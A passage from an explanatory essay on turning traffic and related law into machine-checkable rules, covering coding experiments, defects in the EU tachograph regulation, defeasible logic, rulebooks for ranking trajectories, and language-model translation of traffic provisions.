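| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 2 |
| Each unbroken run above 55 (a tolerance of 5 mph) | 1 |
| Each unbroken run above 60 (a tolerance of 10 mph) | 0 |

If the car logged ten readings a second, the first program would issue about 70 tickets for the same driving, while the other three would issue as many as before. A speeding law doesn't need to define the unit of offence when an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but somebody has to define it once a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. Police officers also commonly overlook speeds 5 to 10 mph over the limit, a tolerance that is just as unofficial. Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, noticed that their programs were far stricter than any officer would be.

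The recording also showed the car exceeding the speed limit on hills, even with cruise control set exactly to the limit. The Uehiro Centre post takes this as an argument for a buffer above the limit, since drivers cannot control their speed perfectly.

Some of the spread must come from the instructions, because students told to follow the letter of the law had reason to issue more tickets than those told to follow its intent. The participants also had no legal training and all worked on a single drive. Still, the experiment shows that a numerical limit does not by itself determine who gets a ticket, or how many. Shay and her co-authors concluded that programmers write their own reading of the law into the code, which then applies it with perfect consistency. They expected these readings to keep varying widely unless a legislature or enforcement agency took precautions, such as drafting a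 software specification and rigorously testing the result.

### Three coders and a copyright act

Lawyers might agree with each other more than computer science students do. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a language for if-then rules based on defeasible deontic logic. They were working on an Australian research project run with Data61, a unit of the national science agency.

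In the first week the three worked without speaking to each other on four exceptions to copyright infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on a list of key terms, such as "is a person". Then they worked alone again, this time on sections about what copyright is, which works it protects and what counts as infringement. They had up to seven and a half hours each week for the encoding.

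A program compared the files as text. For each pair of coders, it divided the number of terms they shared by the average number of terms in their two files. If one coder had used 40 terms and the other 60, and five were identical, the similarity would be 5/50, or 10%. The program compared whole rules the same way. The researchers then tidied the files by hand, standardising capital letters and tenses, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that would not run, and repeated the comparison.

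| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise in shared terms from 4.27% to 57.64% is less impressive than it looks, because the meeting produced a list of terms for everyone to use, which made a large increase almost certain. Tidying alone raised the first week's figure from 4% to 40%, so much of the original disagreement was about spelling. The rules, which state what follows from what, hardly overlapped as written, and their similarity was still below 40% after the meeting and the tidying.

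However, coders can write different rules for the same reading of the law. One section gives the owner of a literary work, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent it out in a sound recording. One coder wrote this as a single rule containing a "not", while another wrote three rules, two of which dealt with computer programs. Both versions were valid. Finding out whether two encodings give the same answers requires an equivalence check, which compares results rather than wording.

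Similar encodings can also be wrong. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. If the other two had done the same, the similarity score would have gone up and the encoding would have been no better. One coder also missed the force of "shall" and recorded the matters a decision-maker must consider as plain facts instead of obligations.

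The researchers warned against generalising from three people. They gave the coders different sections each week so that familiarity with the text could not explain the result, but the second week's sections may have been easier to encode in the same way. The coders had also worked together before, and they did not encode any case law.

The Australian coders marked vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk and a note that a person would have to interpret them. This is sensible when an official is reviewing a file, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 m every second, which leaves no time for someone to interpret a term.

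In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells lay users how the law applies to them. Five of the teams were single computer scientists, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to make the law stricter than it is. This was also true of the teams with a law student, because the two members reasoned about the task differently and had no good way to reconcile their approaches. None of the participants recognised the errors in their tools.

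Students working to a short deadline are not a fair sample of professional developers, though Escher and colleagues argue that real legal software is often written under similar conditions. The first version of Rizaldi and colleagues' merging rule was strict in the same way. It used "if and only if", which comes naturally to programmers but is seldom the intended meaning of a statute.

### A regulation that software already enforces

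Legislators wrote those statutes for people to read and apply. EU Regulation 561/2006 limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive and requires them to rest, but software does much of the enforcement. A tachograph in the cab records the driver's activity, and a program checks the record against the Regulation. Jespersen and colleagues examined the text as logicians and found it unfit for automated checking.

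The Regulation defines a week as running from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday, but it also needs the everyday sense of any seven consecutive days. An event that runs from 23:30 every Sunday to 00:30 on Monday happens once every 168 hours, but never falls entirely within one week as defined. The Regulation addresses this for weekly rests by allowing a rest that falls in two weeks to count towards either, but not both. A program therefore has to try both allocations before it reports a breach.

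"Period" has no definition. In some places it must mean an unbroken interval, but in others it covers a rest with interruptions. A "driving period" is defined as accumulated driving time, which is a number of hours, yet the same definition allows it to be "continuous or broken", which a number of hours cannot be.

The most striking defect is in Article 8(6), which requires a driver who takes a shortened weekly rest to make up for it with extra rest before the end of the third week that follows. The text gives a deadline but no starting point, so on a literal reading, extra rest from three years earlier would count. Someone writing the rule in metric temporal logic would notice the omission at once, because they would have to choose between "eventually, before the deadline", which covers the time from the short rest to the deadline, and "once", evaluated at the deadline, which covers the whole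 record up to that point.

The question could easily arise in practice, because a driver who expects a heavy week might rest longer beforehand and claim the extra rest as compensation. The Regulation is meant to keep tired drivers off the road, and nobody can save up sleep, so the drafters almost certainly meant compensation to come afterwards. But the wording allows both readings, so whoever writes the software has to choose between them.

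Jespersen and colleagues conclude that programmers, rather than legislators, are deciding what is legally correct. They want laws of this sort to be as precise as a mathematical text, so that someone can check them for contradictions and omissions before they come into force. They limit the proposal to laws about clearly defined quantities, not concepts like criminal intent. Several of them worked on a project funded by a company that develops legal software for road transport, which would benefit from laws that are easier to program. But anyone can check the defects they list against the published Regulation.

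### The case for official machine-readable rules

These findings support an argument that public authorities should publish the rules of the road, and other rules that machines have to follow, in a form that machines can use. It has three premises:

1. A machine can apply a vague term only after someone has replaced it with a definite condition.
2. Whoever encodes the rule makes that replacement.
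3. Replacing a vague legal term with a definite condition is a decision about what the law requires, and such decisions belong to a public body.

The first premise comes close to describing how programs work. Even a neural network that learns from examples to keep a "sufficient" distance, without anyone writing down a number, keeps some definite distance in each situation. Anyone who wants to check whether that distance was legal needs a condition to check it against.

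The second premise is currently true, although a court has sometimes already made the decision, as the one in Zweibrücken did for overtaking lorries. The encoder then only has to find the judgment and decide how far it extends.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about legitimacy rather than skill. If a manufacturer assumes a short reaction time in the safe-distance formula, for example, its customers get a car that makes better use of the road, but the people in the car ahead take on part of the risk without being asked. Legislatures and regulators exist to make such trade-offs. Escher and colleagues say that, in legal software generally, changes made in translation escape democratic oversight.

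Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite establish the conclusion, because a public body could make the decisions without publishing any code. It could approve each manufacturer's encoding, publish only the numbers, or publish a set of test cases with the correct answers. Getting from public decisions to public, machine-readable rules requires two more premises, that everyone on a road should be subject to the same rule and that outsiders should be able to inspect it. Both seem reasonable for traffic, where drivers depend on predicting each other.

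### Objections and replies

Hartzog and colleagues argue for discretion in enforcement. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and that officers would overlook trivial breaches. If enforcement becomes cheap and complete, the same words make a harsher law. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that a government which automates one of these should preserve human judgement, and even inefficiency, in the others. Their example is a police officer in Modesto, California, who reviewed about 40 red-light camera cases each morning and rejected roughly a fifth of them. They acknowledge that discretion also gives officers room to single out minority drivers.

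This is a good argument against automatic ticketing. It is much weaker against an official rule for how a car should drive, because publishing such a rule does not oblige the police to punish every breach. An authority can also build leniency into the encoding. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, documents a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the version the technology enforces. Some speed cameras issue tickets only to drivers who exceed the limit by more than 14 km/h. But a fixed allowance applies regardless of a driver's reasons, so it cannot replace a defence such as necessity, which may be available to someone taking an injured passenger to hospital.

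Encoding the law might also freeze its meaning. Courts adapt old words to new circumstances, whereas automated systems, as Hartzog and colleagues warn, are difficult to modify once they are established. A list of vehicles written for Hart's park in 1958 would not have mentioned delivery robots. The reply is that private encodings also freeze the law's meaning, and nobody else can see them. An official encoding can carry a version number and a date, and a single amendment to it can apply to every fleet.

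A government agency with the authority to interpret a law can still encode it incorrectly, and a single mistake can affect every system that uses the encoding. Australia's "robodebt" system matched welfare recipients' data automatically and raised hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, which led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Escher and colleagues note that Colorado's benefits system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no relevant legal text. Outsiders can seldom inspect the systems in use now, so these cases strengthen the argument for publishing an encoding before anyone relies on it. They also weaken the argument for making every vehicle depend on one encoding from the first day.

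A published threshold may also become a target for designers. If the official minimum gap is 30 m, manufacturers may program their cars to follow at 30 m, where a cautious human would have left 50. Jespersen and colleagues observe that readers of legal texts are often adversaries looking for loopholes, as in tax law. One reply is that cars already drive to thresholds chosen by their manufacturers, and a regulator can at least build a safety margin into the official one. The regulator could also keep the general duty of care in force, so that meeting the minimum would not by itself protect a driver or manufacturer from liability. This would discourage the worst gaming, but manufacturers would lose some of the certainty that made an official number attractive.

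Finally, courts have the last word on what a statute means. In Australia they can rule on this only when an actual right, duty or liability is in dispute, so an agency cannot ask a court to confirm its encoding in advance. A car that followed the official encoding exactly might still turn out to have broken the law. The same is true of a car that follows its manufacturer's encoding, so this is hardly a reason to prefer private ones. A legislature could avoid the problem by enacting the code as law, a possibility that Jespersen and colleagues raise, but any bug would then be law until it was repealed. It would be safer for the law to presume that a vehicle complied if it kept to the official encoding, unless someone showed that the encoding's drafters had not considered the circumstances.

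### What governments have tried

"Rules as code" is the usual name for programmes that turn legislation into executable code. Some encode existing statutes. In others, drafters write the legal text and the code together, which can reveal an ambiguity while they can still change the wording. Drafters using this process would probably have reworded Article 8(6) of the tachograph regulation, because the programmer would have had to ask when the interval begins.

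COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, places such efforts on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from legal documents with machine-readable structure and metadata, through tools that check the logic of a draft, to laws written from the outset in special-purpose languages. The project's examples of these languages are RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch, and Catala, a programming language for statutes. Both grew out of work on taxes and benefits, where the rules contain a lot of arithmetic and officials have relatively little leeway.

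Traffic law is a less promising field, for the reasons "sufficient distance" illustrates. The US Federal Highway Administration's database of traffic regulations and the British proposals for a digital highway code would both give developers an official source. How far either one answers the argument about authority depends on what its entries contain. A catalogue of which provision applies on which stretch of road would save developers much searching and help with rules that differ between states. But if the entry for following distance still read "sufficient", each manufacturer would still choose its own reaction time.

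Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires a public authority to begin clarifying its vague safety standard. Under the Act, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and a minister must publish a statement of safety principles that puts this standard into effect. The principles need not be machine-readable, and a manufacturer may still have to supply numerical values.

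## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A van has broken down in the left lane of a road in Queensland, and a solid white line separates that lane from the next one. Section 147 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* forbids drivers on a multi-lane road to change lanes across a continuous line. The obvious formula is:

always, not crossing the solid line

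A car that waits for a gap and steers round the van breaks this formula but not the law, because the section lists seven exceptions after the word "unless". The first covers a driver who "is avoiding an obstruction". A monitor using the formula would report lawful drivers as violators, and a planner that treated it as a hard constraint would keep the car behind the van for as long as the van stayed there.

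NRMA's *When can you cross unbroken lines* explains a similar exception for Australian drivers, who may cross the line down the middle of a road to get round a fallen tree or a broken-down car, but not to pass a slower vehicle or one that has stopped in a line of traffic. So whether a car may pass a stationary van depends on why the van has stopped, which camera images don't always show.

Now suppose nothing blocks the lane, but an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. The list in section 147 includes passing an emergency response vehicle but not making way for one, so any reason to cross the line has to come from another provision. If one requires drivers to move aside when they can do so safely, the driver has a duty to cross a line that section 147, read alone, forbids crossing.

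### Writing the exceptions into the formula

The most direct repair is to list the excuses:

always, if crossing the solid line, then (obstruction ahead or ambulance behind)

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, do this for a related case in German law, a car at a red light with an emergency vehicle behind it. Their basic rule requires the car to be stationary, meaning no faster than 0.1 m/s, with the stop line at most one metre ahead. They attach the exception with an "or":

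always, if at a junction and the light is red, then (stopped at the line, or (priority vehicle behind and over the line))

Manas and Paschke draw each formula as a tree, with predicates at the leaves and operators at the branching points. An exception adds a branch, and an exception to that exception would add a smaller branch to it, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. Programmers can also convert such a tree into a form for training a neural network, though Manas and Paschke leave that for later work.

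Manas and Paschke tested two situations: the red light, and a car that has a green light but must stop for a pedestrian on the crossing. For each, they used one scenario in which the car handled the exception properly and another that they had altered by hand so that it didn't. In the altered red-light scenario, the car stays behind the line and the emergency vehicle collides with it. They count this as a violation, but it satisfies their printed formula. A car standing at the line meets the first half of the "or" regardless of what is behind it, so the formula permits the car to cross but never requires it to.

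Turning the permission into a duty takes two formulas, with the exception moved into the premise:

always, if at a junction, the light is red and no priority vehicle is behind, then stopped at the line

always, if at a junction, the light is red and a priority vehicle is behind, then over the line within five seconds

The five-second figure is invented, and the second formula would still need a condition that crossing is safe. The printed exception is also too broad in another way. Manas and Paschke left out, for brevity, a check that the emergency vehicle has its lights or siren on, so a car would be allowed to run a red light even if the ambulance behind it was just driving home at the end of a shift.

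Their monitor took about 2.7 seconds to evaluate a rule, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 37 m. They suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present. Faster code might fix the delay, but the formula would still need maintenance. One of the seven entries in section 147 refers to a further list of three, and one of those refers to the section on passing cyclists. The government amended section 147 five times between 2014 and 2022, and after each amendment someone would have to edit the formula and check that the brackets still grouped the conditions correctly. An exception such as the one for ambulances is harder to maintain, because it overrides many rules at once and the programmer has to copy it into every one of them.

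### Rules that stronger rules defeat

Defeasible deontic logic keeps the ban as general as the statute makes it and puts each exception in a rule of its own. It marks conclusions as obligatory [O], forbidden [F] or permitted [P]. Forbidding an action is the same as requiring the driver not to do it, and an action is permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it. The solid line then needs three rules and a ranking:

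- *Ban:* [F] cross the line.
- *Van:* if there is an obstruction ahead and the next lane is clear, [P] cross the line.
- *Ambulance:* if an ambulance is behind and the next lane is clear, [O] cross the line.
- *Ranking:* Van is stronger than Ban, and Ambulance is stronger than Ban.

The ranking is called the superiority relation. To establish a conclusion, a program needs a rule for it whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule for a conflicting conclusion. Each of these must either have a condition that fails or be weaker than an applicable rule for the original conclusion. On an empty road only Ban applies, so crossing is forbidden. When the van is there and the next lane is clear, Ban and Van both apply, Van is stronger, and crossing is permitted. With the ambulance behind, crossing is obligatory. Adding the ambulance required one new rule and one new ranking, but no change to the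 ban.

If the programmer forgets to rank Van against Ban, the program draws no conclusion about crossing. This helps during a review because it reveals the missing ranking, but the designer has to provide some default behaviour for when the car is moving.

If the program can't establish that an exception's conditions are met, it doesn't apply the exception, and the ban stands. This suits provisions that put the burden of proof on the driver. In Queensland, for example, a truck driver who passes a "no trucks" sign has a defence if they prove that their destination was on or near that road and that no other lawful route led there.

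All three rules above are defeasible. The logic also has strict rules, whose conclusions always follow from their conditions, and defeaters, which can only block a conclusion. Suppose a defeasible rule classes any stationary vehicle ahead as an obstruction. A queue of traffic in front of the van is a reason to doubt that the van is an obstruction, but it doesn't prove that it isn't one. A defeater with "queue ahead" as its condition would stop the program from inferring an obstruction, and crossing would stay forbidden. A strict rule that a broken-down vehicle is an obstruction would still apply even if there were a queue ahead.

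The logic can also express duties that arise after a breach, by giving a rule a chain of obligations such as "stay in lane; failing that, return to it as soon as it is safe". If the car crosses the line without an excuse, the second duty takes effect, and fulfilling it counts as compensation for breaking the first. By contrast, the temporal formula "always, not crossing the solid line" is false for the whole drive once the car has crossed, so a planner needs a separate formula to favor returning sooner.

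Defeasible logic, like other if-then rules, handles time poorly. In *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, Chan, Li and colleagues use a version that includes time. They also distinguish the person in charge of an event from whoever carries it out, which is necessary when a car has no human driver.

### Forty overtaking manoeuvres in Queensland

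Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encoded the state's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic and compared the program's verdicts with those of human drivers. They used Turnip, the language from the copyright coding experiment. Section 140, for example, bans overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The encoding has an unconditional ban, a permission with those two conditions, and a statement that the permission overrides the ban. Under this encoding, "unless" grants permission whenever the conditions hold. Other sections restrict overtaking further, so for a car passing on the right the program applies sections 140, 142, 144 and 145 together.

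Turnip reasons about terms such as "can safely overtake" but can't determine whether they are true. The researchers wrote 694 database queries to determine this from driving simulator data, using thresholds from traffic research for the vague terms. The program checks legality every twentieth of a second, and one forbidden moment makes the whole manoeuvre illegal. In one 11.1-second example, the program classified 221 of the 222 moments as lawful but the manoeuvre as illegal, because the car failed to take account of an approaching vehicle at the remaining moment. On a real road, a single faulty sensor reading could also make the program classify a whole manoeuvre as illegal.

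For the comparison, the team built eight traffic scenarios with five manoeuvres each. Two were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and three were borderline, with values close to the program's threshold. If the program required 10 m, for example, 9 or 11 m would be borderline and 1 or 20 m would be clear. Eight driving instructors, serving as the domain experts, and 24 ordinary drivers watched simulator videos and judged whether the manoeuvres were legal. Four instructors and six ordinary drivers saw each manoeuvre.

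| Manoeuvres | Judgements | Disagreements with the program | Average agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 27 | 84% |
| Borderline | 240 | 95 | 59% |

When a manoeuvre was illegal, participants also wrote down why. Their reasons matched the program's 86% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones.

Bhuiyan and colleagues take the low agreement on borderline cases as a sign that those cases were truly borderline. It could equally mean that the program's threshold is wrong. Suppose the program requires 10 m and every driver thinks 5 m is enough. The drivers will call both 9 m and 11 m legal, but the program will allow only 11 m, so agreement is 50% even though the drivers have no doubts.

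The clear cases are better evidence, though people still disagreed with the program about one time in six. The researchers attributed many of these disagreements to participants' mistakes. Some participants, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal because it involved overtaking on the left, which Queensland allows in several situations. The researchers are probably right, but if participants don't know the rules well enough for their disagreement to count against the program, their agreement is weak evidence for it too. The published agreement figures also pool instructors with ordinary drivers, and they don't separate manoeuvres whose legality depended on an exception from those where it depended on a distance. A panel of traffic lawyers or magistrates would have been a better standard of comparison.

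### Ranking whole trajectories

Sometimes every available course of action breaks a rule, and the car has to choose the least bad one. Andrea Censi and six co-authors proposed rulebooks for this purpose in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules with two additions. Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory keeps the rule and grows with the seriousness of the breach. A priority order states which rules matter more, and it may leave some pairs unranked. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* under this condition:

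for every rule on which *x* scores worse than *y*, there is a higher-priority rule on which *x* scores better

If the order ranks every pair of rules, the planner first compares the scores on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie.

Take the ambulance again, and suppose the car can let it past in two ways. On trajectory A, the car moves 1.5 m over the solid line for four seconds. On trajectory B, it stays in its lane and drives 10 km/h above the limit for eight seconds to reach a lay-by. The scores are invented:

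| Rule, most important first | A: cross the line | B: speed up |
|---|---|---|
| No collision (impact speed in m/s) | 0 | 0 |
| Solid line (metres over the line × seconds) | 6 | 0 |
| Speed limit (km/h over the limit × seconds) | 0 | 80 |

The trajectories tie on collisions. B does better on the solid line, so the planner chooses B without comparing them on the speed limit. If the speed limit ranks above the solid line, the planner chooses A. If the rulebook leaves those two rules unranked, neither trajectory beats the other, and the planner needs another way to choose.

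The planner never adds a score for one rule to a score for another, so their units don't matter. This avoids the scaling problem that arises when a formula combines the robustness values of several rules. However, the smallest breach of a higher-ranked rule outweighs any breach of a lower-ranked one. If the solid line ranks above the speed limit, the planner would exceed the limit by 60 km/h to avoid putting a tyre one centimetre over the line. Engineers can round small scores down to zero, but they then have to choose a threshold.

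Manas and colleagues describe a variant by Xiao and co-workers that sorts the rules into classes of equal importance and ranks the classes, so any two rules can be compared. It builds on earlier planning methods that relax low-priority rules when the car can't follow every rule. But within a class, a planner again needs a common scale to trade one rule against another.

A rulebook can also favor the wrong trajectory if a rule is missing. A third trajectory, in which the car stays in its lane at a legal speed and holds up the ambulance, violates none of the three rules in the table, so it ranks above both A and B. The rulebook needs a fourth rule that requires making way, ranked above the rules on the solid line and the speed limit.

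A rulebook by itself also doesn't distinguish an excused breach from an unexcused one. In Queensland, a car may legally cross the line to get round a broken-down van, but a score based only on distance and time would count this as a violation. The distinction matters after a crash, when someone has to establish who was at fault. It seems best to encode the exceptions first, by either of the other methods, and to score only the remaining breaches.

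According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, Censi and colleagues tested their rulebook on three scenarios with 15 rules. The scenarios involved an unavoidable collision, a lane change near a junction, and how much clearance to leave while keeping to a lane.

### Where the priority order comes from

All of this assumes that somebody knows which rule is stronger. Henry Prakken's *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017) addresses the wider question of whether vehicles can follow traffic law. According to Manas and Paschke's summary, Prakken argues that reasoning reliably about traffic rules requires representing them formally. The rules are suited to this because they have a clear structure of conditions and obligations, and priority relations between them determine how to resolve conflicts.

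The Queensland Government's regulation supports him to a fair extent. Its drafters mark priorities with a small set of phrases that translate directly into the superiority relation. "Despite subsections (2) to (4)" introduces a stronger rule, under which arrows painted on a lane override the general instructions for choosing a lane at a roundabout. "Subject to section 144A(1)" marks the general rule on overtaking distance as weaker, so the special rule for passing cyclists overrides it.

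That special rule requires at least 1 m between car and bicycle where the speed limit is 60 km/h or less, and 1.5 m where it is higher. On a narrow lane beside a solid line, a driver might be unable to keep this distance without crossing the line. Section 147 lets the driver cross if this is necessary to keep the distance and the driver can do it safely. The 2014 amendments that inserted the distance rule also changed section 147, presumably to add this permission.

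Singapore's official driving handbooks contain a similar conflict and don't resolve it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that one handbook suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while another prohibits crossing a double solid white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a car can't pass it without breaking one of these instructions, unless the lane is unusually wide. The car could follow both by waiting behind the parked vehicle, possibly for hours.

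Lawyers have conventions for cases where the text doesn't specify which rule takes priority. A specific rule overrides a general one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a statute overrides a regulation made under it. A programmer can turn each convention into a ranking of rules, but the conventions sometimes conflict, as when a new general rule contradicts an old specific one. They don't settle the Singapore case either. The instruction about the gap is more specific, since it applies only beside parked vehicles, but it is a suggestion, while the other rule is a ban.

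Maximum penalties are an unreliable guide to which rule should take priority. In Queensland, the maximum is 40 penalty units for passing a cyclist too closely and 20 for crossing a solid line, which fits the way section 147 resolves the conflict between those rules. But overtaking without a clear view and parking across two bays also both carry a maximum of 20 units, and no one would want a car to treat those two offences as equally serious.

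Someone has to choose which rule takes priority in any conflicts that remain, and Bhuiyan and colleagues note that the priorities in Censi's rulebook would have to change from one country to another. In practice, the engineers who write the rulebook make the choice, which raises the same question of authority as choosing a number for a vague term.

One could instead survey the public, since a choice between trajectories A and B is already a survey question, and each answer implies that one rule ranks above another. Fifteen rules can be ranked in about 1.3 trillion ways, so even a perfectly consistent person would have to answer at least 41 such questions to identify their ranking. Real answers might not fit any ranking. Someone may prefer crossing the line to speeding by 10 km/h, but prefer speeding by 1 km/h to crossing the line. That view is sensible, but no fixed ranking of the two rules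 can express it.

The Queensland participants answered an easier question, whether a manoeuvre was legal and why, and some of the instructors still got the law wrong. A survey about priorities would have to distinguish people who think a rule is unimportant from those who misunderstand it, and the majority's preference would still not bind a court.

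## Translating regulation with language models

Anyone who formalises traffic law by hand has to revise the formulas whenever the law changes. Language models can read a section and write a formula in seconds, so researchers have begun to use them for this work. The model has to find the provisions that apply to a situation, split them into separate rules, choose predicates, and write a formula that a parser accepts, all while preserving the meaning of the law. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly.

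### One provision from text to rule

Rule 175 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers at traffic lights to stop behind the white line "unless the light is green". At amber, they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close to it that stopping might cause a collision. In *You Take the High Road, and I’ll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to translate this rule into Logical English, and published its complete answer. Logical English is a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog, a programming language built from if-then rules. Every Logical English statement has to fit a template with blanks, such as "*an agent* must *an action* at *a location*".

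The researchers chose the rule themselves, so the model did not have to find it. The model split the rule at the full stop and, for each of the two sentences, listed the subject, the conclusion, the word expressing duty or permission, and the conditions. This split lost the connection between the sentences: the one about amber lights is an exception to the one before it, because an amber light is not green.

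The model's predicates follow the wording closely. Being too close to stop without risking a collision became a single predicate, which leaves open how close that is, whereas the German junction rules set a braking limit. In slightly simplified wording, the result was:

- the car must stop behind the line, if the light is not green
- the car can go on, if the amber light appears and (the car has crossed the line or is too close to stop safely)

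The stop rule doesn't fit the template the model had just chosen for it, because it has "behind" where the template has "at". A syntax checker catches slips like this and returns the faulty line to the model with an error message, but it can't catch mistakes in meaning. Suppose the light turns amber when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 5 m from the line. The stop rule and the amber rule both apply, so the program concludes that the car must stop and also that it can go on, whereas the Highway Code plainly lets it go on. A defeasible logic could resolve this with one more line ranking the amber rule above the stop rule, but Dal Pont and colleagues leave priorities and exceptions to future work.

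The prompt may have contributed to the mistake. Its only worked example was Rule 171, on stop signs, which the paper encodes as two unconnected rules: the car must stop if there is a stop sign and a solid line, and it can move off if there is a safe gap. At an empty junction both rules apply at once, and nothing requires the car to stop first.

Three reviewers with experience of logic programming assessed the translations of four Highway Code rules. By majority, they found the step-by-step reasoning sound in all four cases and saw no invented content. They judged three translations, including that of Rule 175, faithful to the source, but only one correct after the syntax check. Two had needed repair, and the model fixed neither. If the version of Rule 175 they reviewed resembled the published one, they missed the conflict at amber, perhaps because each line matches the sentence it came from.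 Dal Pont and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Their design also includes small test scenarios for each rule, and a scenario with an amber light and a car close to the line would expose the conflict.

### Worked examples in the prompt

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) had already used this style of prompting to translate traffic law into metric temporal logic. Its prompt contained two traffic rules with finished formulas and showed how to break each rule into parts, formalise each part, and combine them. The researchers tested it on a set of 50 rules, mostly from the German regulation and the Vienna Convention, after replacing vague phrases by hand. GPT-4 translated 72.91% correctly with the worked steps and 43.75% without them. These percentages correspond to 35 and 21 rules out of 48, so the researchers presumably left out the two used as examples.

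GPT-4 and its scores are long out of date, but its errors are still instructive. The most common was using the wrong logical connective, such as "and" for "or". The model also did badly on rules whose logical structure differed from that of the examples, which fits what happened with Rule 175. The researchers intended a person to review and edit every formula.

The reference answers also needed review. One rule in the test set requires drivers to give way to pedestrians and cyclists at roundabouts and crossroads unless sign 205 indicates otherwise. Sign 205 is the German give-way sign, so the rule removes a duty to give way where a sign imposes one, yet a model that reproduced the rule scored a point.

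### Finding the provisions that apply

An autonomous car on the road has to identify which rules apply to its situation before they can be translated. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, concentrated on this task, using four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard. They divided the texts into 310 provisions, each describing one kind of situation. They also drew up 227 scenario tags, arranged as a tree, so that "T-intersection" is a branch of "intersection", which is a branch of "road". They marked by hand which tags each provision involves, then tested whether a model could do the same.

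For every pair of provision and tag, the model had to answer yes or no: does the situation in this provision include this tag? That makes about 70,000 questions. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Jian and colleagues left it unchanged but put a short string of numbers in front of each question, equivalent in length to 20 word fragments. Each tag had its own string, which a training program adjusted until the answers matched the annotations. They compared this with three ordinary methods, always testing on provisions that had played no part in the training:

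| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tune the model on annotated provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Let the model look up passages in a standard on scenarios | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Learned string for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

Recall is the share of correct tags that the model found, precision is the share of its chosen tags that were correct, and F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. When asked directly, the model found nearly every correct tag, but about four in five of the tags it chose were wrong. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, it often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", because these things tend to occur together. After fine-tuning, it chose so few tags that it missed most of the correct ones. The paper's headline improvement of 29.1% is the difference between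 0.804 and 0.513, in percentage points.

Wrong tags matter because the system retrieves a provision only if the current scenario has every tag attached to that provision. If a rule about red lights wrongly carries the tag "crosswalk", the system won't retrieve it for a car at a junction with lights but no crosswalk. A missing tag makes the system retrieve a rule where it doesn't apply. Even with the learned strings, about a quarter of the chosen tags were superfluous. The paper doesn't make clear whether its later stages used these tags or the hand-made ones.

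In the next stage, the model turned the retrieved provisions into lists of things the car must and must not do. The test data came from OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios, which the researchers cut into shorter segments and reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. On a measure of word overlap, the system scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best ordinary methods. Jian and colleagues wrote the reference answers by hand, but based them on the same matching of laws to scenarios that their system uses, which probably gave it some advantage. The same model did well on driving-test questions worded like the law, so it seems to have learned many of the rules but not how to identify when they applied. A larger model might need less help with this, but the study used only one model.

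The team also fitted a compliance monitor to 20 autonomous vehicles in a national competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The monitor flagged 85% of the systems for crossing lane markings illegally and more than half for failing to give way to someone with priority, such as an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian on a crossing. Experts confirmed these results, which is good evidence that the monitor raised few false alarms, but not that it caught every violation. The derived requirements are sentences, such as a ban on overtaking a car that is signalling left. To produce a formal specification, someone still had to turn them into conditions that a monitor can evaluate, and the main text does not explain how this was done.

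### What the scores measure

An easy way to grade a translation is by word overlap, which means counting the words it shares with a reference answer and computing an F1 score from the count. Jian and colleagues also counted shared pairs of neighbouring words, which partly accounts for word order, and used BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than spellings. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word's context, then matches each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text, so paraphrases get credit.

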